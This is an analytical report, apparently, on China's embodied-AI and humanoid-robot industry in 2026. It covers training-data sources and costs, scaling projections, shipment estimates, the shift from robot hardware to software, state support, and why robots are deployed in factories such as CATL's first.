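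Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Zhang Jianzhong of Moore Threads called the lack of physical data the greater challenge. His support for the data argument is more credible than that of people who sell data, because he sells the processors that larger models need.

In 2025, Han, Gao's co-founder, pointed to a shortage of talent. This is difficult to test, but it fits with Guo's statement to the panel that Spirit AI wants to make its scaling law steeper, so that the model learns more from each hour of data. That work depends on skilled engineers.

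### Can one bottleneck explain both dates?

A shortage of hours of data alone can't explain why a milestone would come in 2027 and household robots in 2034 or later. A dataset would have to double only every 14 months to grow from 1 million to 100 million hours in eight years, and Generalist's nearly doubled in five months. Wang Xiaogang plans to reach 10 million hours by 2027. If that is enough, the shortage should end long before 2034. Even Yao's 100 million hours could be in reach by about 2030 if today's largest dataset doubled every six months.

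The two dates make more sense if they refer to different levels of reliability. AgiBot's results allow a rough projection if we assume that the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), keep rising linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. At the pace between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, AgiBot's robot would reach 75 percent success with about 750,000 hours and 90 percent with 11 million. At its slower average pace since 300 hours, it would need about 3 million and 130 million. Reaching 99 percent would take billions of hours in either case. The exact numbers mean little, because the projection extends far beyond the four data points it is based on and the tasks are single actions such as pouring or pushing. But gaining the last few points of reliability clearly takes far more data than reaching a decent success rate.

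Practice on a specific job can reduce the amount of data a robot needs. GEN-1 reached 99 percent on selected jobs with about an hour of robot data for each. Yao likewise thinks that learning from demonstrations alone rarely gives a stable 99 percent in open settings, and that robots must improve through trial and error on the job, according to *一亿小时，通往物理AI的涌现时刻* (申, 2026). A factory can justify such practice because its robot repeats a few tasks, but a household robot faces far more tasks, and each home is different.

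It may also be too early to collect the data that homes require. Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, told Yicai Global that a robot should score 70 out of 100 before it starts work in a real setting, where it can learn to score 90 or more. If the same applies to homes, robots can't collect data on large numbers of household failures until they are good enough for people to let them in. Gao's milestone would come first, followed by years of learning in homes. A data bottleneck would then be compatible with both of his dates.

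It doesn't produce the number eight, however. Yao's forecast shows how loosely such dates are tied to data. He wants 100 million hours, yet expects a GPT-3.5 moment between the end of 2027 and early 2028. In July 2026 Maniformer had reached the million-hour level and was aiming for a capacity of around 10 million. Yao admits that no single company can collect 100 million hours, but even ten companies with Maniformer's target capacity would have to start almost at once to meet his date. 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* that Yao also sees two obstacles besides data: robots of different types lack a shared way to represent the physical world, and each failed attempt is slow and may break something. No published scaling law includes either obstacle, or the number of mistakes a robot must make in people's homes before people can rely on it.

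## Where could the missing data come from?

Robot companies have seven main sources of training data, ranging from internet videos to robots already at work. The cheap sources contain little information about how a robot's own body should move, and the sources that record this movement fully are expensive or still scarce. *具身智能迈向2.0* (喻, 2026) reports that many Chinese companies moved towards cheaper sources in 2026, giving lightweight recording devices to people at home and at work instead of relying on halls full of robots.

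The prices below are for China (seven yuan is about one US dollar). They come from *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) and a later article by 喻.

| Source | What it records | What is missing | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet video | People and objects moving, from any angle | Force, exact hand positions, a robot's body | Nothing to record, but processing costs money |
| Head-worn cameras | Hands at work, from the wearer's viewpoint | Force, touch, a robot's body | 40 to 50 yuan at the cheapest, and about as much again for processing |
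| Hand-held grippers and similar devices | The path and grip of a robot-like hand | The arm's joints and limits, usually force | 100 to 300 yuan |
| Teleoperated robots | Camera images, joint positions and commands | The variety of real homes and workplaces | 500 to 1,000 yuan |
| Simulation | Every position and force, as the computer calculates it | Realistic soft objects | Mostly computing and design work |
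| Video from world models | A robot doing a task it never did | Measured commands and forces | Mostly computing |
| Robots at work | Images, commands and results, including failures | Tasks that robots can't yet do | Partly covered by customers who pay for the work |

Most developers combine several of these sources. In *π0.5*, Physical Intelligence says that web data helps a robot know which objects belong where, while recordings from simpler robots can teach it movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists a Qwen model from May 2026 whose training data included real robots, first-person human video and 7.2 million simulated examples.

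### Learning from people

Gao told KrASIA in 2025 that internet video could improve a robot's generalisation to unfamiliar objects by 60 to 80 percent. He gave no starting rate, so a rise in success rate from 10 to 17 percent would fit his claim.

A camera on the worker's head gives a more useful view than most internet video because it shows roughly what a robot's own camera would see. The best recent evidence comes from Nvidia's GR00T 2, released on 9 November 2026. Nvidia trained the model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, along with recordings from hand-held grippers and teleoperated robots. On 72 tasks, average progress rose from 50 percent without the first-person video to 70 percent with all of it, 易 reported. At the cheapest Chinese rates, recording and processing that much video would cost 32 to 40 million yuan. The same number of teleoperated hours would cost 200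 to 400 million.

The gain also depended on software that worked out the hand movements in the video and matched them to a robot's body. Even then, the video doesn't record what the hands feel or how hard they press. 易 describes a seamstress, for example, who feels whether the cloth is aligned and adjusts her grip as she sews.

Hand-held grippers avoid part of the mismatch between human and robot hands. The person uses the same kind of two-fingered gripper as the robot, so the gripper's path and opening can serve almost directly as training targets. Xiaomi's 20,000 hours of such recordings, which almost tripled its robots' success rate, would cost 2 to 6 million yuan at the prices above. But the recordings don't capture the person's arm, which can reach round a tap in a way that a robot's elbow would not allow.

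Suppliers therefore sell several kinds of recording. Maniformer, AgiBot's data subsidiary, offers head-camera footage of people using bare hands, bare hands with motion-tracking wristbands, or grippers. Noematrix, another Chinese company, films from the head and both wrists. It says it has collected more than 100,000 hours in over 50 cities, according to 喻.

### Teleoperation and its halls

A teleoperated robot records its own images, joint positions and commands, so no human movements have to be converted into robot movements. This makes teleoperation data the industry's gold standard, but it is also the most expensive kind to record. The 20,000 hours behind *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* would cost 10 to 20 million yuan at current prices, and a million hours would cost 500 million to 1 billion yuan.

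Data collection is limited by its setting as well as by money. Operators usually work in a hall with fixed lighting, the same objects and set procedures, so their recordings contain few of the accidents and interruptions of a real workplace. On 28 August 2026, news emerged that Beijing's first training centre for humanoid robots had suspended operations. RealMan, the company that ran the centre in its early days, described the suspension as an upgrade. RealMan's representative told reporters that the centre had gathered tens of millions of movement clips but was still essentially a laboratory.

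Other data-collection halls are growing. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has over 150 robots at its own base, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers and wants to build a million-hour dataset, according to Yicai Global. Teleoperation also remains useful for the last stage of training, which needs far less data. Generalist's GEN-1, for example, used only about an hour of robot data per task.

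### Spirit AI's thousand contractors

Spirit AI employs about 1,000 contractors across China who wear recording equipment at home or in factories. Reuters saw dozens of young people wearing sensors repeatedly open fridges, unlock safes and cut vegetables at the training centre in the company's Beijing office, according to AsiaOne's version of the report.

In February 2026 Spirit AI said it had more than 200,000 hours of interaction data and planned to exceed 1 million by the end of the year. If it already had 1,000 contractors, each would have to supply about 18 usable hours a week to meet that target. This is realistic for full-time work, even if only half of each day's footage is usable, but much less so if many of the contractors record part-time.

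The company also says its wearable devices cut the cost of data by 90 percent compared with teleoperation, but doesn't say which costs this includes. At market prices, data collected without robots is between 40 and 90 percent cheaper, depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared. Yao Maoqing, who runs Maniformer, told 申 that such data usually costs half as much as data from real robots, and less than a third as much in some settings. Spirit AI's figure is therefore possible but optimistic, and more plausible if it excludes processing costs.

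Processing first-person video costs about as much as recording it, Li Yonglu, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told a forum in Shanghai. People have to cut long recordings into separate tasks and describe each one in words. His team also pays to store recordings it isn't using because it is reluctant to delete them. Bad data is even more expensive, because a company may not discover the problem until it has trained and tested a model. By Li's estimate, one wrongly collected hour can cost 20 to 30 times as much to fix, 喻 reported.

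### Gao's change of mind

In about August 2025, a year before the Reuters interview, Gao told KrASIA, "I don't think large-scale data collection makes much sense at this stage." He argued that robot hardware was changing quickly and that recordings made on one robot body lose much of their value on the next. He said Spirit AI's algorithm didn't need massive data collection, and that some companies were spending too much on data and too little on the quality of their models. More than 95 percent of Spirit AI's training data came from the internet.

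Six months later Spirit AI was advertising its 200,000 hours and planning for five times as many. By September 2026 it was relying "overwhelmingly" on real-world data, according to Reuters. Reuters was contrasting real-world data with simulation, and the term could include internet video, so the report doesn't show how far the 95 percent has fallen.

The change is partly smaller than it looks, because Gao's hardware argument applied to collection halls, and footage of a person wearing sensors doesn't become obsolete when a company redesigns its robot. But his other argument, that massive collection was unnecessary, is hard to reconcile with using 1,000 contractors. He most likely changed his mind as the evidence for scaling improved and wearable devices made collection cheap. That would be sensible, but such a quick revision of a basic belief about what robots need is also a reason to treat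 his dates as tentative, even though he is one of the field's better-informed forecasters.

### Clean data and "dirty data"

At other Chinese training centres, an operator may repeat a movement more than 50 times to get one clean example that is precise enough. Buyers encourage this. For example, a list of wanted datasets from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau includes teleoperated movements that are highly consistent, fast and accurate.

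Gao says Spirit AI's models improve faster on what he calls "dirty data". The company gives its collectors a goal but no script. Someone told to pack a bag might open it, drop a bottle, pick it up and move a book out of the way. The recording includes the mistake, the recovery and the steps between tasks, which a clean example of "put the bottle in the bag" would leave out. Collecting data this way is also cheaper, because the company doesn't discard 49 attempts to keep one.

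Spirit AI titled its blog post about v1.5 "Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models". Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026) describes the company's evidence for this claim, a comparison of two models. Researchers at the company pretrained one model on scripted demonstrations and the other on the same amount of varied, unscripted data, then fine-tuned both on new tasks. The second model learned the new tasks faster and ended with a lower prediction error on recordings it had not seen.

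The announcement doesn't give the number of hours, the size of either gain or any success rates on a robot. A bigger problem is that the two datasets differed in both variety and cleanliness. The second model may have done better because it was trained on more kinds of task, in which case varied data with the mistakes removed might have worked even better. Training a third model on such data would have shown whether it does. Spirit v1.5's first place on RoboChallenge doesn't show this, because its rivals differed from it in many other ways.

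Other research mostly supports using varied data. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a Toyota Research Institute paper by Lin, Arora and colleagues, attributes robot models' limited generalisation to gaps in what the available robot data covers. The 2025 paper *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* found that adding more kinds of task helped more than adding demonstrations of the same tasks, but that differences between operators, especially in speed, could hinder a model's learning.

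Huang Yongtao, chief data scientist at Ant Group's robotics company, had the same trouble with a simple parcel-picking task. Some of his operators moved slowly or hesitated, and the robot learned to stop with its arm half extended. The team fixed this by collecting several hundred new examples from its fastest operator, according to 喻.

"Dirty" data can therefore help or harm a robot's training. New objects, new rooms and recoveries from mistakes teach the robot something useful, while an operator's hesitation mostly teaches it to hesitate. Labels like those on π0.7's training recordings, which mark speed, quality and mistakes, let a model learn from both. If such labels work as well for other models, the best approach may be to collect messy data and label it carefully, though the labeling would use up some of the money saved by not cleaning the data.

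### The dispute over simulation

In a simulator, engineers can run thousands of virtual robots at once without damaging hardware, and they know every position and force exactly. Many companies use simulation to reduce training costs, but Spirit AI largely avoids it. Gao told Reuters that simulation works well for solid objects but still has trouble with flexible ones, such as electric cables.

Physics supports his view. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a mug, but a cable needs many more because it can bend at any point along its length. How it bends also depends on its stiffness and friction, which are hard to measure. A robot that practised on slightly inaccurate simulated cables might learn a technique that fails on real ones. This problem affects Spirit AI directly because its robots handle flexible wire harnesses at CATL.

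Galbot takes the opposite approach and trains mostly on simulated data. Its GraspVLA model, from 2025, learned to grasp from a billion simulated frames and could then pick up real objects it had not seen. Nvidia reported the same year that adding simulated data to real data improved the performance of its GR00T N1 model by 40 percent. The simulated data consisted of 780,000 movements, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, and took 11 hours to generate.

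Neither result contradicts Gao, who says simulators handle grasping and moving solid objects well. But real data hasn't solved the problem of soft objects either, which weakens his argument. The models that averaged 8 percent with soft objects on Table30 had trained on real demonstrations.

Simulation may also be the only practical source of some data. The August panel hosted by 虎嗅 mentioned nuclear power stations, where collecting data on failures would be dangerous, and the stresses inside a robot's arm, which no video shows. One of the four speakers worked for Lightwheel, which sells simulated data.

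Simulation appeals to developers of household robots mainly because it can supply an unlimited number of homes. In June 2026 ACE Robotics and two research institutes in Hong Kong and Shenzhen presented Kairos-HomeWorld, which generates a whole virtual home from a sentence. Earlier systems mostly generated single rooms. Kairos-HomeWorld draws a floor plan, converts it to 3D and arranges the furniture, then refines the scene and adds objects. Each home has on average more than 15 objects that a robot can pick up or move, according to *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots* (Jiang, 2026).

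This could help robots cope with unfamiliar layouts, which a collection hall can't offer. But fifteen movable objects is very few for a home, since a single dinner table can hold a dozen. The developers call the scenes "a robust foundation" for training, but the useful evidence would be a robot that did better in real homes after training in them.

World models can also create examples without anyone recording them. Engineers give the model a picture and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot carrying out the task. A second model then estimates which joint movements would have produced that video. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.5 on 50 such videos for each of eight new actions. Its success rate averaged 47 percent, ranging from 15 percent for moving a computer mouse to 90 percent for pressing a button. That is impressive for actions nobody had demonstrated on the robot, but far below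 what a customer would accept. The generated movements are only as realistic as the physics in the world model's videos, so they may also go wrong with cables and cloth.

### Robots already at work

A working robot records its own failures at the job it has to do, which no other source can. Robotera co-founder Xi Yue told Yicai Global that the company's parcel-handling robots were fairly inaccurate on their first day but improved considerably with practice. The improvement took several months for an early robot, and he expects better data to cut that to a few weeks.

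Robots can also pool what they learn. Yao told 申 that a task one robot needed days to learn took 100 robots only minutes. Three days divided by 100 is about 43 minutes, so this is plausible if 100 robots learn almost 100 times as fast as one.

The supply is still small and covers few tasks. If Spirit AI had 50 robots working 16 hours a day for 300 days, they would record 240,000 hours, more than the company's total in February, but nearly all of it would show the same few jobs. In Chatani (2026), *人の「経験」をロボットの学習データに 中国Synapath.Ai、相次ぎ資金調達*, the chief technology officer of Synapath similarly says that too few robots are at work to cover a wide range of tasks. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion because Synapath turns films of people working into robot training data, but the number of robots supports it.

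Learning from failures also requires people. The usual method is to let the robot try, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and add the correction to the training data. Yang Lixin, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told 喻 that the method will be hard to commercialize if every robot needs a full-time human supervisor.

A method called HIL-UMI is meant to collect the corrections without the robot. A person uses a hand-held gripper to collect data on the situations the model handles badly, then engineers retrain the model and repeat the process. 肖 (2026) reports in *从HIL-UMI看物理AI的规模化难题，启元机器人如何布局真实世界学习？* that performance approached 100 percent. The method's lead researcher is chief scientist at a company that wants to sell household robots and would benefit greatly from being able to correct them before selling any.

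### What the people wearing the cameras earn

Collecting human data has become a large business. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that pays people to film themselves cooking, folding clothes and cleaning, increased its revenue from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*. JD.com plans to have up to 600,000 people help collect 10 million hours of data within two years. The American robot maker Figure has received 37.5 million videos from 112 countries through its own app.

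The people in the videos get a small part of this money. At one Chinese clothing factory, workers get an extra 10 yuan (about $1.45) an hour for wearing a head camera while they sew, and nearly all of them now wear one.

Maniformer's public app advertises up to 45 yuan an hour, but the basic rate is 20 yuan, and it pays only for footage that passes inspection. 易 wrote that a reporter who spent half an hour on chores such as wiping a table had just over 20 minutes of footage accepted and earned less than 10 yuan. Collectors also rent the device, for 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 otherwise. Someone who recorded for six hours in a day at the normal rent and had 70 percent accepted would keep about 7.50 yuan per hour of recording after rent at the basic rate, or 25 with the highest bonus.

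Data companies sell such recordings for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Their markup isn't all profit, because they also pay for equipment, processing and recruitment, and a customer may reject footage the company has already paid for.

Less is known about privacy. 易 found that many of the factory's workers didn't much care where their videos went. A worker at the bottom of the supply chain has no way of knowing which company's robots learn from the videos. Staff at labour agencies also mentioned the idea of having people at certain "confidential institutions" wear cameras as they work, but 易 could not confirm that anyone had done so. In homes, a head-mounted camera also films the wearer's family, visitors and anything left on the table. Reuters didn't report what Spirit AI pays its contractors or what they and their households have agreed to.

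When pay is by the accepted hour, a collector earns most by repeating an easy chore that reliably passes inspection, and a data company earns most by filming many similar hours in one place. Li Yonglu said this conflicts with model developers' desire for a wide range of tasks, movements and settings. If Spirit AI is right that variety matters most, the company will probably have to pay extra for it.

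## Why did Chinese humanoid makers turn from hardware feats to software in 2026?

By 2026 Chinese companies could build humanoids that danced, sprinted and did backflips, but most of their customers wanted them for research or entertainment. To sell large numbers of robots to factories and shops, the makers needed to give them better brains. Investors had started asking for this too. Early that year, according to The Star's *China’s humanoid robot makers pivot from ‘body’ to ‘brain’*, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that the industry and its investors had focused on prototypes in 2024 and the "body" in 2025, and would focus on the "brain" in 2026.

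### What the feats needed

Unitree's robots danced on state television in 2025, and at the 2026 gala they did backflips and leapt over platforms. In February 2026 the Shanghai company MirrorMe launched Bolt, a full-size humanoid that it said ran at 10 metres per second, and released a video of the robot outrunning the company's founder. Beijing also held a half marathon for humanoids in 2026, a distance that mainly tests batteries, motors and joints.

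People call these hardware feats, but they depend on software too. A robot needs strong, light motors for a backflip, and it also needs a controller that tells them what to do many times a second. Engineers usually train this controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator. For a dance, they take a recording of a human dancer, adapt it to the robot's proportions and reward the simulated robot for copying it. A typical reward at each instant is:

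r = exp(−k · Σ (q_j − q̂_j)²)

Here q_j is the angle of joint j, q̂_j is the angle it should have at that point in the dance, and k sets how quickly the reward falls as the errors grow. A perfect match earns 1. If k is 2 and the squared errors add up to 0.5, the reward is about 0.37. Engineers vary the simulated floor's friction and the simulated robot's weight so that the controller will also work on a real machine. Unitree trains complex movements in simulation with Nvidia's Isaac Lab software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026).

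Everything in that formula concerns the robot's own body. The manufacturer knows the weight and length of every part, and the robot touches nothing except the floor. It could do the dance without a camera. Running is similar, except that a target speed replaces the recorded dance.

Folding a towel is much harder for a robot to learn than a backflip. The robot's joint angles don't show whether the towel is folded, so the reward has to depend on the towel itself. The simulator must therefore model the towel accurately, and the robot must recognise it through its cameras. The same arm movement may fold one towel and drop another. The robot also has to interpret what a person means by "fold". Learning to land a backflip teaches a controller almost nothing about towels, and the Unitree G1 never folded one in the *RoboColosseum* trials.

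Irving Chen, a regional director at Unitree, made a similar distinction in July. He said the company's performances showed its hardware was becoming reliable and scalable, but didn't show intelligence suited to productive work, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away* (2026).

### How many humanoids, and who buys them?

The most quoted figure for China's humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 is more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) attributes the figure to an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. The committee did not disclose how it counted, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

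Three market research firms counted about half as many. Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own count, and TechNode reported the other two in *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

| Who counted | Shipped worldwide, January to June 2026 | China's share |
|---|---|---|
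| Committee of 100 | About 41,000, calculated from its Chinese total | 97 percent |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 77.9 percent |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | No total, but the top five makers are Chinese and have 86 percent |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 97 percent |

The 40,000 figure is hard to believe. By Counterpoint's count, the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about 16,700 together, and Galbot came third with just over 1,100, so smaller companies would have had to ship more than 20,000. A looser definition of "shipped" wouldn't explain the gap. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so its highest figure is only 10 percent above its lowest. The committee may have used a broader definition of a humanoid. The research firms disagree about definitions too, since IDC's figures imply nearly 6,000 robots from outside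 China and Smart Analytics Global's imply fewer than 600. A fair estimate for China is around 20,000, still several times the number a year earlier.

The Next Web reported that universities and research institutes made up most of the customers. Unitree, for example, earned 74 percent of its humanoid revenue from research and education in the first nine months of 2025 and 9 percent from industry. Counterpoint estimates that entertainment, research and the production of training data together made up over 60 percent of shipments across the whole market in the first half of 2026. Reception and guide work made up about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent.

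Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, says industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70 percent of shipments, up from about 50 percent a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Part of the gap could come from robots that record training data, which one firm might classify as research and another as commercial. Counterpoint's breakdown is probably more accurate because it is more detailed and fits better with Unitree's accounts.

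### Why those customers weren't enough

A university laboratory may need a few humanoids and a dance show a few dozen, but a factory might order hundreds, and then more, if it found a robot cheaper than a worker. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) points out that research budgets and investors' money can support demand from laboratories and shows, whereas factory demand depends on reliability, running costs and how soon the robot pays for itself.

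MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities that a factory wanting its money back in two years can pay up to 160,000 yuan for a robot that replaces a worker costing 80,000 yuan a year. Chinese industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The founder of UBTech, a large humanoid maker, has said that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. On the same assumptions, a robot that does half a worker's job is worth only 80,000 yuan. Software that doubled its output would be worth another 80,000 yuan per robot to the customer, without any change to the motors. Working night shifts would raise all these values, but the robot would still have to do the job well.

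Competing on hardware was also getting harder. MERICS describes a price war among China's makers, which number around 150. Unitree's quarterly gross margin fell from 58.4 percent to 50.6 percent by the third quarter of 2026. A better robot brain would give a company an advantage that competitors couldn't copy by buying the same motors.

### Unitree's money

Unitree is the clearest case of a hardware company turning to software. It listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026 at 150.80 yuan a share. The price reached 1,100 yuan that day and had fallen to 404 by mid-October.

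Unitree had planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan and assigned 2.02 billion of it, or 48 percent, to developing AI models for robots. Over 26 percent was for new hardware and nearly 15 percent for factories able to make about 20,000 robots a year. Net proceeds were 5.92 billion yuan, so unless Unitree enlarges the model project, it will receive about 34 percent of the money, not the nearly half that news reports often cite.

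Unitree's research and development spending rose 250 percent from a year earlier to 127 million yuan in the third quarter, or 19 percent of revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). The company attributed the increase mainly to robot models and computing power, but also to a larger research team and new products. It gave no breakdown, so the share spent on software rather than new hardware is unclear. At the third-quarter rate, the 2.02 billion yuan set aside for models would cover nearly four years of all Unitree's research and development, so the company either plans to spend the money slowly or expects its costs to rise much further.

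Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in August that AI models were the company's largest investment in both money and staff. In October he said Unitree was developing its own models while working with Chinese and foreign companies that make large language models, according to *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (Hu, 2026). This looks like a sensible hedge, given how well general language models controlled robots that autumn.

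### The other companies

Several competitors announced models or raised money for them in 2026. The figures for ACE Robotics come from Gulf Times' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026).

| Company | Work on robot brains | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | GO-1 model in 2025, *GE-Act 2.0* in September 2026, GO-3 planned for autumn 2026 | Revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 |
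| UBTech | Published its Thinker model in early 2026 | About 820 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services in 2025 |
| Dobot | Said in February 2026 that its own VLA ran its Atom humanoid | Listed in Hong Kong |
| LimX Dynamics | Operating system for robot agents, January 2026 | Raised $200 million in early 2026 |
| Galbot | Separate models for grasping, navigation and shops, then VLAs for industry | Raised 1.1 billion yuan in June 2025 |
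| X Square Robot | Foundation models are its main business | Raised 1 billion yuan in January 2026 |
| ACE Robotics | Kairos world models | Raised over $100 million in the first half of 2026 |

The word "turn" fits Unitree, UBTech and Dobot fairly well, because they sold robot bodies before they promoted their own models. AgiBot had already announced a general model in 2025. Galbot, X Square and ACE Robotics built their businesses around intelligence from early on. So did Spirit AI, which Han and Gao started after Han's 2023 essay on robots' lack of intelligence. These companies received more money and attention in 2026 but did not change direction.

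Makers of robot bodies might also feel threatened by companies like ACE Robotics, which puts its software on humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and Fourier and plans to have them in at least 1,000 shops within a year. If customers start choosing robots for their software, a maker without good software of its own could become a supplier to such companies, much as many phone makers build handsets around Google's software.

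### What the government wanted

The Chinese government named embodied AI in its 2025 work report and made it a priority in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. MERICS connects this to a shrinking workforce, rising wages and President Xi Jinping's view that digital technology should serve the "real economy". Dance performances by robots do little to address these concerns. One official roadmap calls for doubling the density of robots in manufacturing by 2030, and Shanghai's plan for 2025 to 2028 includes breakthroughs in algorithms among its goals.

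The support is large but hard to measure. A national venture capital fund and three regional ones are to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics, but that money is also for other emerging technologies. Some local governments pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts to buyers of humanoids. Others pay for centres where robots record training data.

Companies developing robot brains need recordings, and these centres need robots to make them, so the shift to software creates orders for robot bodies. UBTech's order book includes such data centres, and Leju Robotics has supplied several. A source close to investors told Reuters that local governments could provide 80 to 90 percent of the initial investment in such centres and joint ventures. The same source estimated that some robot companies would lose 60 to 70 percent of their valuation without revenue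 from data centres, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). The estimate comes from one anonymous person, but it suggests that some of the money behind the shift is state spending on both the robots and the data.

Officials have also tried to cool the boom they helped start. In November 2025 a representative of the national planning agency warned that a crowded humanoid market could lead to overcapacity and less money for research. After Unitree's volatile debut, the securities regulator informally told banks that it was raising the listing standard for humanoid companies. They would have to show recurring revenue and either narrowing losses or real innovation, according to a report by The Information repeated in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026). One Reuters source said that listings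 had effectively frozen, while another said that they had only slowed.

This gives companies a reason to continue the turn to software, and to describe whatever they are doing as AI innovation. It can't have started the turn, because Dobot and UBTech were already promoting their models in February.

### Dependence on Nvidia

The turn to software also moves Chinese companies from a field they lead to one where they depend on an American supplier. China has 63 percent of the key companies in the humanoid parts supply chain, although it still imports some high-end components, and Unitree can sell robots for less than half the price of foreign equivalents. But the software used to train and run robot brains comes largely from foreign firms, above all Nvidia.

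Unitree, AgiBot, Galbot, UBTech and EngineAI were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside a robot. Galbot has used Nvidia's simulator to create training data. Nvidia also develops AI models for robots, so it competes with some of the companies it supplies. American export controls have mostly not covered Jetson-type chips, but MERICS warns that this could change as the chips become more powerful.

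ACE Robotics trains on chips from Nvidia and from two Chinese suppliers, Rhino Tech and Digua Robotics. Wang Xiaogang, its chairman, said this diversified the supply chain and that hardware costs needed to fall significantly. Replacing Nvidia entirely would be harder, because developers would also have to rebuild work that relies on its simulators and programming tools.

### Is it a real change or a story for investors?

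There are good reasons to suspect that the turn to software was a story for investors. On 26 October Unitree's shares traded at 465 times its earnings over the previous year, compared with an average of 38.5 for makers of general equipment in September. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a company they expected to keep selling robots mainly to laboratories. Leo Wang, a venture capitalist, called the wider investment wave "campaign-style innovation", a Chinese phrase for a rush into whatever sector the government favours.

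Some of the evidence for the change is also weak. State media emphasized the World Robot Conference in August, where Global Times' *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026) described one company's wall of more than 30 screens showing robots at work and none dancing. The videos were still demonstrations, and other exhibitors put on dances, athletic routines and robot fights. UBTech says its robots reach 99.9 percent accuracy with Thinker at jobs such as moving boxes, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't measure speed.

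Unitree's accounts support both views. Its research spending rose 191 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 263 million yuan. Its selling expenses rose 202 percent, to 230 million yuan, partly because of promotion such as the Spring Festival gala. Unitree is therefore spending far more on software than before while continuing its dance performances, which still attract customers and investors.

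Published models are better evidence than announcements because outsiders can test them. Spirit AI, UBTech and ACE Robotics have all released some. Published models also show how far a company has progressed. Unitree's UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 has 6 billion parameters, slightly more than π0.7, but the company trained it on only about 2,500 hours of real robot data. AgiBot used up to 30,000 hours for *GE-Act 2.0*. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different kinds of data, but Unitree seems to have started late.

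On balance, Chinese humanoid makers have shifted their spending toward software but have barely begun to change what they sell. Unitree made a profit of 113 million yuan in the third quarter, presumably nearly all of it from robots bought for their hardware, and that income helps pay for the AI models. On 1 November, AgiBot proposed a more useful measure of progress called Worken, which combines the number of robots in use, the hours they work by themselves and how much they get done. Customers could check it against their own production records, which they can't do with a backflip or a benchmark score.

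## Why would factories come first, and what are the robots doing there?

A factory can use a robot with only one skill, as long as the robot rarely fails. Spirit AI's robots at CATL mainly connect test plugs to batteries, and engineers can train a robot on that single job until it is reliable. A household robot that could do only one chore would stand idle most of the day.

Factories also make the one job easier to learn. Batteries arrive at the same station, at the same height and under the same lights, and someone can move a shelf that blocks the robot's arm. Trained staff are a few steps away when the robot gets stuck. The owner knows what the job costs in wages and can calculate what a robot is worth. Each attempt also produces a recording of the exact work the robot needs to improve at. Han told KrASIA in 2025 that the best training data would eventually come from robots already with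 customers, which was one of his reasons for building robots as well as models.

In the same interview, Han agreed with some investors' view that robots should go first to government projects, then to businesses and finally to consumers. He said governments can choose controlled settings and factories are fairly structured, but every home is different. He ranked consumers as the largest market and government as the smallest, so robot companies are starting in smaller markets where the work is feasible.

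### Battery plants before car plants

Han didn't think every factory was a good customer. Carmakers have already automated most of their production lines, he said, and the jobs still done by people tend to be too complex for today's robots. He thought parts factories, such as battery plants, made more sense because they employ more people on simpler work. Tesla could try humanoids in car assembly because it owns the factory, but he suspected that companies copying Tesla had misunderstood its approach.

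The digest of Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) casts doubt on the second half of this, describing battery lines as highly automated too, with little room for humanoids to replace existing industrial robots. Both accounts can be right if the remaining room is at stations such as final testing, which CATL says relied heavily on manual work. Battery plants would then be a good place to start, but the market would be limited to the robots needed to fill the gaps between machines.

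### What the robots do at CATL

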